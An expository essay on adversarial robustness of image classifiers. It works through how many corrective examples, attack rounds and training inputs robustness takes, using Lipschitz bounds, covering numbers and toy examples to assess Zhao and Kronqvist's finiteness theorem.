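# How many adversarial examples it takes to make a classifier locally robust, and whether a few are enough

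## Local robustness and the three things one can count

A classifier is a function that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of the ten digits for a scan of handwriting. The input is a list of m numbers (for a small grey image, one brightness value per pixel). The classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Neural networks trained to do this can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still go wrong when someone shifts those inputs by an amount too small for a person to notice. One remedy is to collect such shifted inputs, label them correctly and make the classifier get them right. When people ask how many shifted inputs this takes, they may mean any of at least three different questions.

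### A classifier with two inputs and two labels

Suppose m = 2, the labels are A and B, and their scores are 2x₁ and x₂. A training input at (0.5, 0.8) with true label A gets a score of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so the classifier labels it correctly. Its score gap, meaning the score for the true label minus the highest score for any other label, is 0.2.

If someone can change each of the two numbers by at most ε = 0.1, the inputs they can reach form a square around the original. This square is the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input. Distance here means the max norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, so the "ball" has corners. For an input of m numbers, it is an m-dimensional cube.

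At the corner (0.4, 0.9) the scores are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so the classifier labels it B. That corner is an adversarial example, meaning a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong even though it classifies the original correctly. The classifier still labels the other three corners A. It mislabels only a thin triangle at the adversarial corner. The triangle covers one sixteenth of the square's area, so a randomly chosen point would miss it fifteen times out of sixteen.

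A classifier is locally robust, or ε-robust, if it gives the same answer throughout the perturbation ball of every training input that it classifies correctly (Zhao and Kronqvist, 2024, *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*). The toy classifier fails at ε = 0.1 and passes at ε = 0.05, where the worst corner still scores 0.90 against 0.85. The definition ignores training inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a classifier that answers A to everything satisfies it. Anyone pursuing local robustness therefore has to track ordinary accuracy too.

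We can repair the toy classifier by requiring it to label the point (0.4, 0.9) as A, which makes that point a corrective example. Zhao and Kronqvist require the score gap at such a point to be at least δ, a small positive number (they suggest 0.00001). Adding 0.15 to every A score gives a gap of 0.05. Because both scores are linear, this corner is still the worst point of the square, so the whole square is now safe and one corrective example was enough. Neural networks are nonlinear, so fixing the worst point in a ball can leave other points in it misclassified, or cause new misclassifications.

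### How attacks work

Finding the bad corner took no search. Lowering x₁ hurts A, raising x₂ helps B, so an attacker does both as far as the rules allow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, which tells how the error responds to each coordinate, and then moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

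x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This single step finds the worst point exactly for a linear classifier with two labels, but for a network it only estimates that point from the slope at one place, though often well. With ε = 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, FGSM raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the point back into the ball if it has left. Attackers usually start it from a random point in the ball and may restart it several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same MNIST network against increasingly thorough attacks, all with ε = 0.3. It classified 95.6% of test images correctly under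 FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current classifier at every step and trains it on the resulting inputs with their true labels, so the examples keep up with the classifier as it changes. The aim is to find weights that minimise the loss at the worst point of each ball. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this and cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The thin triangle in the toy example gives some idea why. Training on a weak attack can also fail. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks trained only on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD.

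### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. It is certified when someone has proved it for every allowed change. The distinction matters because an attack can prove that a classifier is not robust at an input by finding an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists.

Checking the whole ball exactly would be better but is hard. Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard linear program can decide whether any input in the ball with that pattern is an adversarial example. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and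 stated that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Their solver proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, for which 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, because it could ignore many of the units along the way.

A problem is NP-complete, roughly, if a solution is quick to check but finding one is as hard as for any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example in a max-norm ball is NP-complete, and that the complementary problem, proving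 that it has none, is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any choice of weights makes the classifier robust, even at one input, is a level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes.

Verification stays coNP-complete even for networks only four units wide, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes Soltanalian's result that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make exact verification easy either.

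All of this concerns worst cases, and people do verify real networks. In the 2025 annual competition for verification tools, a typical task gave a tool a digit classifier, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The tool earned points for a proof or a counterexample and none if it ran out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call network verification "an open problem". So most researchers, including Zhao and Kronqvist, estimate robustness by how often an attacker succeeds.

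That estimate can be fairly accurate. On networks small enough to find the true nearest adversarial example, Marro and Lombardi compared it with the nearest one found by a pool of seven attacks. The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 2% to 5%. This check is impossible on networks too large to verify, which are the ones people mostly care about.

Using a pool of attacks is important because a single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD, for instance, follows the gradient of a loss that goes flat when the network is extremely confident, which leaves it no direction to follow. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for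 the smallest change that changes the classifier's answer, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four breaks it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. One classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the PGD versions and 0.00% under the other. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and passing it does not prove that a model is robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it and calls it a popular benchmark.

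### Lipschitz constants and covers

If a classifier's scores can't change faster than some fixed rate, and it classifies one point correctly by a large enough margin, then it also classifies every point in the neighbourhood correctly. The Lipschitz constant L bounds this rate, so no output score changes by more than L per unit of change in the input. In the toy classifier, L is 2 because the A score changes by 2 for each unit of x₁.

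Consider a classifier with a single input, so m = 1, and a training input at 0.5. With ε = 0.1 the perturbation ball is just the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose L = 5 and the score gap at some corrective example is 0.3. Moving away from that example, the true label's score falls by at most 5 per unit while a rival's rises by at most 5, so the gap closes by at most 10 per unit. It cannot vanish within a distance of 0.03. That distance is the correction radius r, within which the answer is guaranteed to stay correct. Four corrective examples, each safe out to 0.03 on both sides, take care of the whole interval:

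```
0.40               0.50                0.60
 [===================x===================]    perturbation ball
(-----o-----)       (-----o-----)             corrective examples
          (-----o-----)       (-----o-----)   at 0.425, 0.475, 0.525, 0.575
```

A cover of a region is a set of points whose balls of a given radius together contain the region, and the covering number is the size of the smallest cover. Here it is four, because the ball to be covered is 0.2 wide and three intervals of width 0.06 cover at most 0.18.

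Some researchers design the network so that the constant is fixed in advance. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use networks whose layers keep L at 1 (for straight-line distance), so a large enough score gap at an input certifies its whole perturbation ball.

### Three counts

"How many examples does robustness take?" can refer to corrective examples, rounds of attack, or training inputs. The answers differ by enormous factors, and a small number for one implies very little about the other two.

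For a fixed training set, one can count how many corrective examples the classifier must get right, with gap δ, before no adversarial example is left around the training inputs it classifies correctly. The toy classifier needed one, and the interval above needs four if the argument uses only L. Zhao and Kronqvist proved that a finite number always suffices when a solution exists, but they note that the number can be too large to compute with.

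The number of rounds is how often one has to attack the classifier, correct it and attack again. With an idealised attack oracle that returns an adversarial example whenever one exists and otherwise confirms that there is none, the loop would end with a guarantee. For ReLU networks, such an oracle would have to solve an NP-complete problem every time. In practice, the number of rounds does not determine the number of corrective examples, since a procedure may add one example per round or attack all 60,000 MNIST training images in a single round. Adversarial training for 100 passes over MNIST generates six million examples, each aimed at a classifier that has changed by the next step.

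Neither number measures how well the classifier will do on new inputs. The repaired toy classifier is now safe around (0.5, 0.8), but not around a new input at (0.2, 0.5), which is also truly an A. It classifies that input correctly, with scores of 0.55 against 0.50, but a shift of 0.1 in each coordinate changes the scores to 0.35 against 0.60, and the classification becomes wrong. Perfect robustness on the training set doesn't show how many training inputs are needed before robustness extends to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood PGD on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images.

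## Why a finite number of corrective examples is enough

A perturbation ball contains infinitely many inputs, so it isn't obvious why correcting finitely many of them should be enough. Zhao and Kronqvist's proof is only a few lines long and has several gaps. Some are easy to close, but others limit how useful the theorem is.

### From infinitely many constraints to finitely many

The starting point is a network that someone has already trained, with weights ŵ. Zhao and Kronqvist take the training inputs that this network classifies correctly and look for new weights w that solve the robust fine-tuning problem:

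minimise ‖w − ŵ‖²
such that the network with weights w gives the correct label at every point of the perturbation ball of each of these inputs

Here ‖w − ŵ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, so the aim is to change the network as little as possible. The condition stands for infinitely many constraints, one for each point of each ball. In the larger networks that Zhao and Kronqvist fine-tuned, w also has more than 100,000 components.

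Optimisation researchers call this kind of problem a semi-infinite program. A common approach is to solve it with only a finite subset of the constraints, as *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes for the design of experiments. One can then look for the constraint that the solution violates most. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) gives algorithms for convex problems, in which every local optimum is global, that satisfy all the constraints after finitely many rounds. Fine-tuning a neural network is not a convex problem, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

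Zhao and Kronqvist also keep a finite subset. They call the result the adversarial correction problem:

minimise ‖w − ŵ‖²
such that f_y(x̃; w) ≥ f_j(x̃; w) + δ for every corrective example x̃ with true label y, and every other label j
and the training loss at w is no higher than at ŵ

Here f_j is the score for label j, so the first condition requires a score gap of at least δ at every corrective example. The second condition maintains performance on the ordinary training data. The infinite problem has no such condition because every ball contains its training input, so the network must already classify that input correctly.

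The number δ can be tiny, but the argument fails without it. The first version of Zhao and Kronqvist's paper, from September 2024, had no theorem and required only that the true label's score be at least as high as the others. A tie meets that condition, and misclassified inputs can be arbitrarily close to a tie. The October version added both δ and the theorem.

### The proof

The theorem is that there is a finite set of corrective examples for which an optimal solution to the adversarial correction problem, if one exists, also satisfies all the infinitely many constraints of the robust fine-tuning problem.

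The first step is the one from the interval example: the gap closes by at most 2L per unit of distance. If a corrective example has a gap of at least δ, and x′ is another input at distance d from it, then

gap at x′ ≥ δ − 2Ld

and this is positive whenever d < δ/(2L). The network therefore gives the right label everywhere within a correction radius of

r = δ/(2L)

apart from possible ties at exactly that distance. (Zhao and Kronqvist have δ/L here, which is one of the gaps.)

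Each ball is a cube, so we can cut it into finitely many small cubes that extend at most r from their centres, and put a corrective example at each centre. Every point of the ball then lies in one of the small cubes, where the network's answer is correct. There are finitely many training inputs, so the total number of corrective examples is finite too.

In general, this step relies on the balls being compact, which in a finite-dimensional space means that they are bounded and include their edges. If a collection of open sets covers a compact set, then finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. When r is the same for every example, we don't need compactness because the grid gives an explicit finite cover.

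The proof also assumes that L is finite. This is a mild assumption for most networks, because the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Attention layers, which language models use, are an exception. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that their output can change arbitrarily fast if the input is large enough. But *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) collects finite bounds for attention on any bounded region of inputs. These bounds are enough because the proof only considers inputs inside the perturbation balls.

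A finite L can still be very large, and then even a large score gap gives little protection. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap for ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. It was 10.2 at the photograph and fell to zero within a straight-line distance of about 0.07.

### Five points, then twenty-five

The ball from 0.4 to 0.6 needed four corrective examples when r was 0.03. With r = 0.02, each example protects an interval of width 0.04, so the ball needs five, at 0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58.

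The intervals only just meet, for instance at 0.44. If L = 5 and δ = 0.2, then δ/(2L) is exactly 0.02, so the scores could tie where the intervals meet. Requiring a slightly larger gap of 0.21 prevents these ties, because the answer then cannot change at distances less than 0.021 from an example.

With two inputs the ball is a square, and the same spacing in both directions gives 5 × 5 = 25 points. (With m inputs it gives 5ᵐ.) Here is the grid for the toy classifier with scores 2x₁ for A and x₂ for B, around the training input (0.5, 0.8) with true label A:

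```
 x₂
0.88    x     o     o     o     o
0.84    =     o     o     o     o
0.80    o     o     o     o     o        o  correct
0.76    o     o     o     o     o        =  tie
0.72    o     o     o     o     o        x  wrong
       0.42  0.46  0.50  0.54  0.58   x₁
```

For this classifier L = 2, so r = 0.02 requires a gap of just over 0.08 at all 25 points. The original classifier fails this test, but the repaired one, which adds 0.15 to every A score, passes with a smallest gap on the grid of 0.11, at (0.42, 0.88). Checking the 25 points therefore proves that the whole square is safe. One point was enough earlier only because we knew that the scores were linear, whereas the covering argument requires us to know only L.

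### Gaps that are easy to close

The toy classifier also shows that δ/L is too large a radius. At (0.5, 0.8) the gap δ is 0.2 and L = 2, so δ/L is 0.1. The corner (0.4, 0.9) is exactly that far away in the max norm, and the classifier gets it wrong. The formula δ/L accounts for a change in only one score, but the true label's score can fall while the rival's rises. Dividing by 2L instead gives a radius of 0.05, which is safe.

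The factor of 2 is standard in other papers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, prove that when L = 1 in the max norm, the label doesn't change within a radius of half the gap. Brau and colleagues give a formula for a family of distances, which divides the gap by 2L in the max norm and by √2·L for straight-line distance. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) gets a slightly larger radius by dividing the gap by the sum of the two labels' separate constants. For the toy classifier these constants are 2 and 1, so the radius is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067, which is exactly the distance at which the classifier first makes a mistake.

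Correcting the formula halves the radius, so the grid needs about twice as many points along each coordinate. But the radius is still positive and the number of points still finite.

A second gap is that Zhao and Kronqvist state their theorem for a finite set of adversarial data, which they define as inputs that the network gets wrong. Only one of the 25 points in the grid above qualifies. All the adversarial examples in the square have x₁ below 0.45 and x₂ above 0.8, so squares of radius 0.02 around them leave most of the ball uncovered.

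The points in the ball that the classifier already gets right also need protection, because fine-tuning changes the weights, and a more flexible classifier could correct the misclassified region while making new errors elsewhere in the ball. The condition on the training loss doesn't rule this out, since it limits only the overall loss on the training inputs. This gap closes if the set can include any point of the ball, with its true label, whether or not the original network gets it right. The proof then works unchanged, and it no longer needs an attack to supply the points, since anyone can write down a grid in advance.

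The robust fine-tuning problem and the definition of ε-robustness also cover different training inputs. The problem constrains the network only around inputs that the original network classified correctly, whereas the definition covers the inputs that the network being assessed classifies correctly. Fine-tuning may correct the classification of a training input that the original network got wrong. That input's ball was not constrained, so it may contain adversarial examples, and the new network would then fail the definition despite solving the problem. To avoid this, it is enough to choose the list of inputs before fine-tuning and claim robustness only for those.

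### The Lipschitz constant of a network that doesn't exist yet

The bound L causes more trouble. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* uses the same kind of grid to check a finished network, so its L describes one fixed function. In adversarial correction, we have to choose the points before we find the network. If the new network is steeper than the old one, the correction radii shrink and gaps open between the points. Adding points to fill those gaps produces another network, which may be steeper again.

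This process could go on forever. Suppose δ = 0.2 and solving the one-input problem with k corrective examples always produces a network with L = 5k. Each example then protects an interval of width 0.04/k, so all k together protect a total width of at most 0.04, however large k is, while the ball is 0.2 wide. A network that is right at k evenly spaced points and wrong in between must have a steepness roughly proportional to k, so a sufficiently flexible network could behave this way.

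The proof therefore needs one value of L that holds for every network the fine-tuning might produce. Zhao and Kronqvist justify their assumption by noting that weights are bounded in practice, and give ±10⁶ as an example. They don't include such a bound among the constraints, but adding one is easy and ensures that a common L exists.

However, it can be extremely large. In the max norm, a layer's constant is at most the largest weight times the number of inputs that each unit receives. In the larger of Zhao and Kronqvist's two MNIST networks, the units of the four layers receive 9, 144, 1,568 and 100 inputs (assuming 3 × 3 filters, which fits the stated total of 162,710 weights). Multiplying these four numbers together, with a weight limit of a million for each layer, gives L ≈ 2 × 10³². With δ = 0.00001, the correction radius is about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸. Brau and colleagues call products of this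 kind "overly pessimistic", and real weights are usually much smaller than a million, but the stated bound guarantees only this radius.

The objective, which Zhao and Kronqvist's proof does not use, can give us a common L without an explicit limit on the weights. Suppose there are weights w* that give a gap of at least δ throughout every ball and don't raise the training loss. Then w* satisfies the constraints of the finite problem no matter which corrective examples we choose. An optimal solution can't be further from ŵ than w* is, since otherwise w* would be a better solution. So the optimal solutions all lie in a fixed region around ŵ, and over that region L has a finite upper bound that doesn't depend on the grid. This argument requires such a w* to exist, and it covers only optimal solutions, because weights that merely satisfy the constraints could be arbitrarily far from ŵ.

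Another option is a network whose L doesn't depend on its weights. Zhang and colleagues built one from units that compute the max-norm distance between their input and a stored vector and add a constant. Moving the input by some amount can't change its distance to a fixed vector by more than that amount, so each unit has L = 1, and so does any stack of such layers. Brau and colleagues review many other layers with this property, mostly for straight-line distance.

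The estimate of L must not be below the true value, because an L that is too small makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others on a program that certifies robustness. One model had a certificate for 98.42% of the MNIST test images, yet attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius. They point out that a common way of computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small.

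### When no solution exists

The theorem needs the condition "if one exists" because some training sets have no robust classifier. For example, if two training inputs have different labels and their perturbation balls overlap, no classifier can be correct throughout both balls. Adding corrective examples can't help, since each one adds constraints and removes none.

If the balls are far enough apart, some robust classifier exists. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this for inputs made of zeros and ones, where any two different inputs are at distance 1 in the max norm. A classifier that compares distances to the nearest training input of each label has L = 1 and a gap of 1 at every training input, so it is robust out to a radius of 1/2. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants are enough to certify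 its answers on a finite set of points, then some classifier gives the same answers there and certifies all of them with a single global constant.

But these classifiers can take whatever form the proof requires, whereas Zhao and Kronqvist have to work with a particular network. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may not be able to make that network ε-robust. Even if it can, the finite problem has two extra conditions. The gap condition is the easier one to meet. Because the balls are compact, a robust network without ties has a smallest gap over all of them, and that gap is positive, so a small enough δ satisfies the condition.

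The training loss is harder to deal with. A network can classify every training input correctly but with less confidence than before, which raises the loss, so the infinite problem could have a solution when the finite one has none. *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques* (Kronqvist, 2024), a lecture on the same work, removes this mismatch by putting the loss condition into both problems. In practice, Zhao and Kronqvist let the loss rise by a small amount. They expect this may be necessary with a larger set of corrective examples, and the theorem may need a very large set.

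Finally, the theorem requires a solution that meets every constraint, and Kronqvist says in the lecture that there is no hope of finding or verifying a global optimum for networks of this size. He would be happy with "an almost feasible solution". That is reasonable if the goal is to improve robustness, but the proof no longer holds. If a corrective example's gap is smaller than δ, it protects a smaller neighbourhood than the cover assumes, and if the network still misclassifies the example, it protects no neighbourhood at all. Either case can leave a hole in the cover where an adversarial example may lie.

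## How large the covering bound is, and whether it can be beaten

The covering argument also gives an explicit number of corrective examples, which Zhao and Kronqvist don't calculate. For one small image of a numeral, that number can be thousands of digits long or as small as one, depending on a single ratio.

### Counting the small cubes

The perturbation ball of one training input is a cube of side 2ε, and each corrective example protects a cube of side 2r around itself. Spanning the large cube along one coordinate takes ε/r small cubes, rounded up. A grid needs that many along every coordinate, so for m coordinates and n training inputs the total is

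n × ⌈ε/r⌉ᵐ = n × ⌈2Lε/δ⌉ᵐ

The brackets mean rounding up, and the second form uses r = δ/(2L).

The grid covers a single ball with the fewest small cubes possible. Let k be ε/r rounded up, and assume k is at least 2. Mark k evenly spaced values along each coordinate, from one face of the ball to the opposite one. Neighbouring values are 2ε/(k − 1) apart, which is more than 2r. These values give kᵐ points, and any two of them differ by more than 2r in some coordinate, so no small cube contains two. A cover therefore needs at least kᵐ small cubes, which is the number the grid uses.

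When k = 2, the marked points are the 2ᵐ corners of the ball. If r is even slightly less than ε, each small cube can contain only one corner, so the number of cubes needed jumps from 1 at r = ε to 2ᵐ.

### Digits and small photographs

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels, so m = 784. Zhao and Kronqvist scale the pixel values from 0 to 1 and use ε = 0.1. Suppose L = 1, which is generous for an ordinary network.

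With the suggested δ of 0.00001, the correction radius is 0.000005 and each coordinate needs 20,000 small cubes. One image then needs 20,000⁷⁸⁴ corrective examples, or about 10³³⁷². Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Covering all 60,000 training images adds only about five to the exponent.

With δ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 and the count per image is 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. Doubling δ to 0.2 raises the radius to 0.1, which equals ε, so the clean image alone protects its whole ball.

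CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so m = 3,072. Zhao and Kronqvist use ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. If r = ε/2, one photograph needs 2³⁰⁷² corrective examples, or about 10⁹²⁵. If instead L = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it needs about 10¹¹⁶⁶⁶.

| 2Lε/δ | One digit (m = 784) | One photograph (m = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10²³⁶ | 10⁹²⁵ |
| 3 | 10³⁷⁴ | 10¹⁴⁶⁶ |
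| 10 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10³⁰⁷² |
| 20,000 | 10³³⁷² | 10¹³²¹³ |

These figures include inputs that aren't valid images, because the perturbation ball extends below 0 for a black pixel and above 1 for a white one. Excluding those inputs halves the range of each fully black or fully white pixel. At r = 0.05, a single small cube then spans that range, so these pixels no longer add to the exponent. For a digit with 600 such pixels, the count falls by a factor of about 10¹⁸¹, from 2⁷⁸⁴ to 2¹⁸⁴, which still leaves about 10⁵⁵ corrective examples for one image.

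### The ratio in the base

In the covering bound, the ratio 2Lε/δ is raised to a power set by the dimension. The dimension of a given set of images is hard to change, so the ratio is the part worth trying to reduce.

The ratio of δ to L matters more than either value alone. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gaps and L by ten, but it changes neither the ratio nor the classifier's answers. A gap of 0.00001 is a problem only because it is tiny compared with 2Lε, the most the gap could fall between the centre of the ball and its surface.

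The clean images are enough only if the gap at each of them is at least 2Lε, and whether that is realistic depends on L. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a largest measured value of 19.28 for a network trained on MNIST, and an upper bound of 727 from multiplying the layers' constants. Those values are for straight-line distance, and the constant in the max norm can be up to √784 = 28 times larger. If, for illustration, L = 20 and ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 would mean 40⁷⁸⁴ corrective examples per image, about 10¹²⁵⁶, and the clean image would be enough only if its gap were at least 4.

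A function that meets this requirement exists whenever inputs with different labels are far enough apart, but *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) includes the caveat that such a function existing doesn't show how easy one is to learn. Some researchers build networks with a small L for this purpose.

Requiring a larger δ in the correction problem makes the cover smaller, but it also makes a solution less likely to exist, because it can exclude networks that are perfectly robust. For example, a network whose gap is 0.01 throughout every ball has no adversarial examples, yet it doesn't meet a requirement of 0.2.

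At the other extreme, a weight limit of ±10⁶ guarantees only a bound of L ≈ 2 × 10³² for the larger MNIST network. The ratio is then about 4 × 10³⁶ at δ = 0.00001, and the count for one digit is about 10²⁸⁷⁰¹. Every tenfold increase in L adds 784 to the exponent.

That bound is the product of the layers' separate constants. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) derives sharper bounds, one of which multiplies the layers' matrices of absolute weights together first and then takes the largest row sum. This can lower the bound a great deal for trained weights, but not when all we know is that the weights lie within ±10⁶, because that range includes a network with every weight at +10⁶. If that network's biases are not negative, all its ReLU units are on for ordinary images, and its scores rise at roughly the rate that the product gives. A useful count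 therefore needs a bound on L that uses the actual weights, or a constraint that keeps L small. *Parseval Networks* (2017) makes a similar point about learning in general, arguing that because covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension, controlling L is critical for both robustness and accuracy on new inputs.

### Covering in straight-line distance

The covering number grows exponentially with the dimension m in any norm, not just when the covering uses cubes. The lecture notes *Advanced Statistical Theory II* (Neykov and Akpinar, 2019) show that the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover a ball of radius ε is between (ε/r)ᵐ and (1 + 2ε/r)ᵐ. The lower limit holds because each small ball has only a fraction (r/ε)ᵐ of the large ball's volume. For the upper limit, we keep adding centres more than r apart inside the large ball until no more fit. The balls of radius r around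 these centres cover the large ball, while the balls of radius r/2 don't overlap, so their volume limits how many there can be. For m = 784 and r = ε/2, the limits are about 10²³⁶ and 10⁵⁴⁸.

A cover needs even more examples when the attack and the guarantee use different distances. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, but the network's guarantee holds within a straight-line distance of 0.1. The corners of the perturbation ball are then 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 away from the clean image. Comparing volumes shows that a cover needs at least 10⁸⁸⁹ corrective examples, whereas one is enough if the guarantee uses the max norm with the same radius.

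### A bad function for every smaller set

The cover can't be smaller, and if all we know about the scores is their Lipschitz constant, a set of corrective examples can't guarantee robustness without covering the ball.

Suppose someone uses fewer corrective examples than the covering number, and counts the training input as one of them. Then some point z₀ in the ball is farther than r from every example. Let ‖x − z₀‖ be the max-norm distance from x to z₀. Give the true label the score L‖x − z₀‖ and every other label the score −L‖x − z₀‖. No score changes faster than L, and

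gap at x = 2L‖x − z₀‖

At every corrective example the distance is more than r, so the gap is more than 2Lr = δ, and the classifier meets all the constraints. But at z₀ the gap is zero, which means the scores tie. Since there are only finitely many corrective examples, their gaps all exceed δ by at least some c > 0. Raising one rival's score by c therefore keeps every constraint satisfied and makes the classifier mislabel z₀.

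The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 shows this with numbers. With L = 5 and δ = 0.2 the correction radius is 0.02, and the cover needs five points. Suppose we use only four, at 0.425, 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575. The point 0.45 is 0.025 from the nearest of them, so take it as z₀. The true label gets the score 5|x − 0.45|, and its rival gets 0.04 − 5|x − 0.45|:

```
 x      0.425    0.45    0.475    0.50    0.525    0.575
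 gap     0.21   -0.04     0.21    0.46     0.71     1.21
```

All four corrective examples have gaps above 0.2 and the training input at 0.50 is correct, yet 0.45 is an adversarial example.

The same construction is known in optimisation, where the problem is to find the lowest value of an unknown function. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, divides a cube into equal cells and imagines an opponent who answers every query with 0. If there are fewer queries than cells, some cell contains no query, and the function may dip inside it. Finding the minimum to within an error τ over a cube of side 1 takes at least (L/2τ)ᵐ queries. Our gap function has constant 2L, the ball has side 2ε, and the dip to exclude has depth δ. Substituting these values gives (2Lε/δ)ᵐ, which is the covering count before rounding. Since the opponent always gives the same answer, choosing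 later queries based on earlier answers doesn't help in this worst case.

Many functions are easier than the worst one. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study how many evaluations it takes to find a near-maximum of a function and prove that it is one. The number is roughly proportional to the integral, over the whole region, of

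1 / (max f − f(x) + τ)ᵐ

where τ is again the permitted error. Regions where the function is far below its maximum contribute little, so a few points are enough there. For score gaps the danger is at the minimum, so points can be sparse wherever the gap is large.

A constant function requires the most evaluations. Every point is a maximum, but Bachoc and colleagues note that certifying this takes about (L/τ)ᵐ evaluations, because an unseen bump could lie between any two neighbouring sampled points. Similarly, a network whose gap is exactly δ throughout a ball is completely robust there, but someone who knows only L and the values at sampled points still needs the full grid to prove it.

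### One network is not every function

None of this settles how many corrective examples a neural network needs. Zhao and Kronqvist's theorem concerns the optimal solution to the correction problem, the weights closest to the original ones within a single architecture, rather than every function that satisfies the constraints. The covering bound would be tight for that network only if the network could represent a hidden dip at z₀ and the weights with the dip were closer to the original than any weights without one.

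The first condition is fairly easy to meet. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, a single unit computes the max-norm distance to a stored point, and the dip requires little more than that. A network with 162,710 weights surely can't have an independent dip in each of 10²³⁶ places, but one dip is enough to break the guarantee.

The second condition can easily fail. Take the toy classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂ again, and let fine-tuning change all six of its weights, meaning two coefficients and a constant for each label. Require a gap of 0.05 at the bad corner (0.4, 0.9) and nothing else. The smallest change that achieves this gives approximately

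- score for A: 2.015x₁ + 0.034x₂ + 0.038
- score for B: −0.015x₁ + 0.966x₂ − 0.038

The gap still falls when x₁ goes down or x₂ goes up, so (0.4, 0.9) is still the worst point in the square, and the whole ball is safe. The gap at the training input also rises, from 0.20 to about 0.35, which lowers the training loss there. The new classifier has L ≈ 2.05, so 2Lε/δ is about 8.2 and the covering bound is 9² = 81 corrective examples, although one was enough.

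When the scores depend linearly on the weights, there is a more general reason to expect a smaller number. The correction problem is then convex if the training loss is convex. Under mild conditions, the optimum of a convex problem with infinitely many constraints is also the optimum when only some of them are kept, and the number kept need not exceed the number of variables. For the toy classifier, that is at most six constraints. The argument fails for the larger MNIST network because its scores are not linear in its weights. Other weights, closer to the original ones, could satisfy the chosen constraints and still misclassify other points in a ball. If the argument did hold for this network, 162,710 constraints would be enough, however large the covering number.

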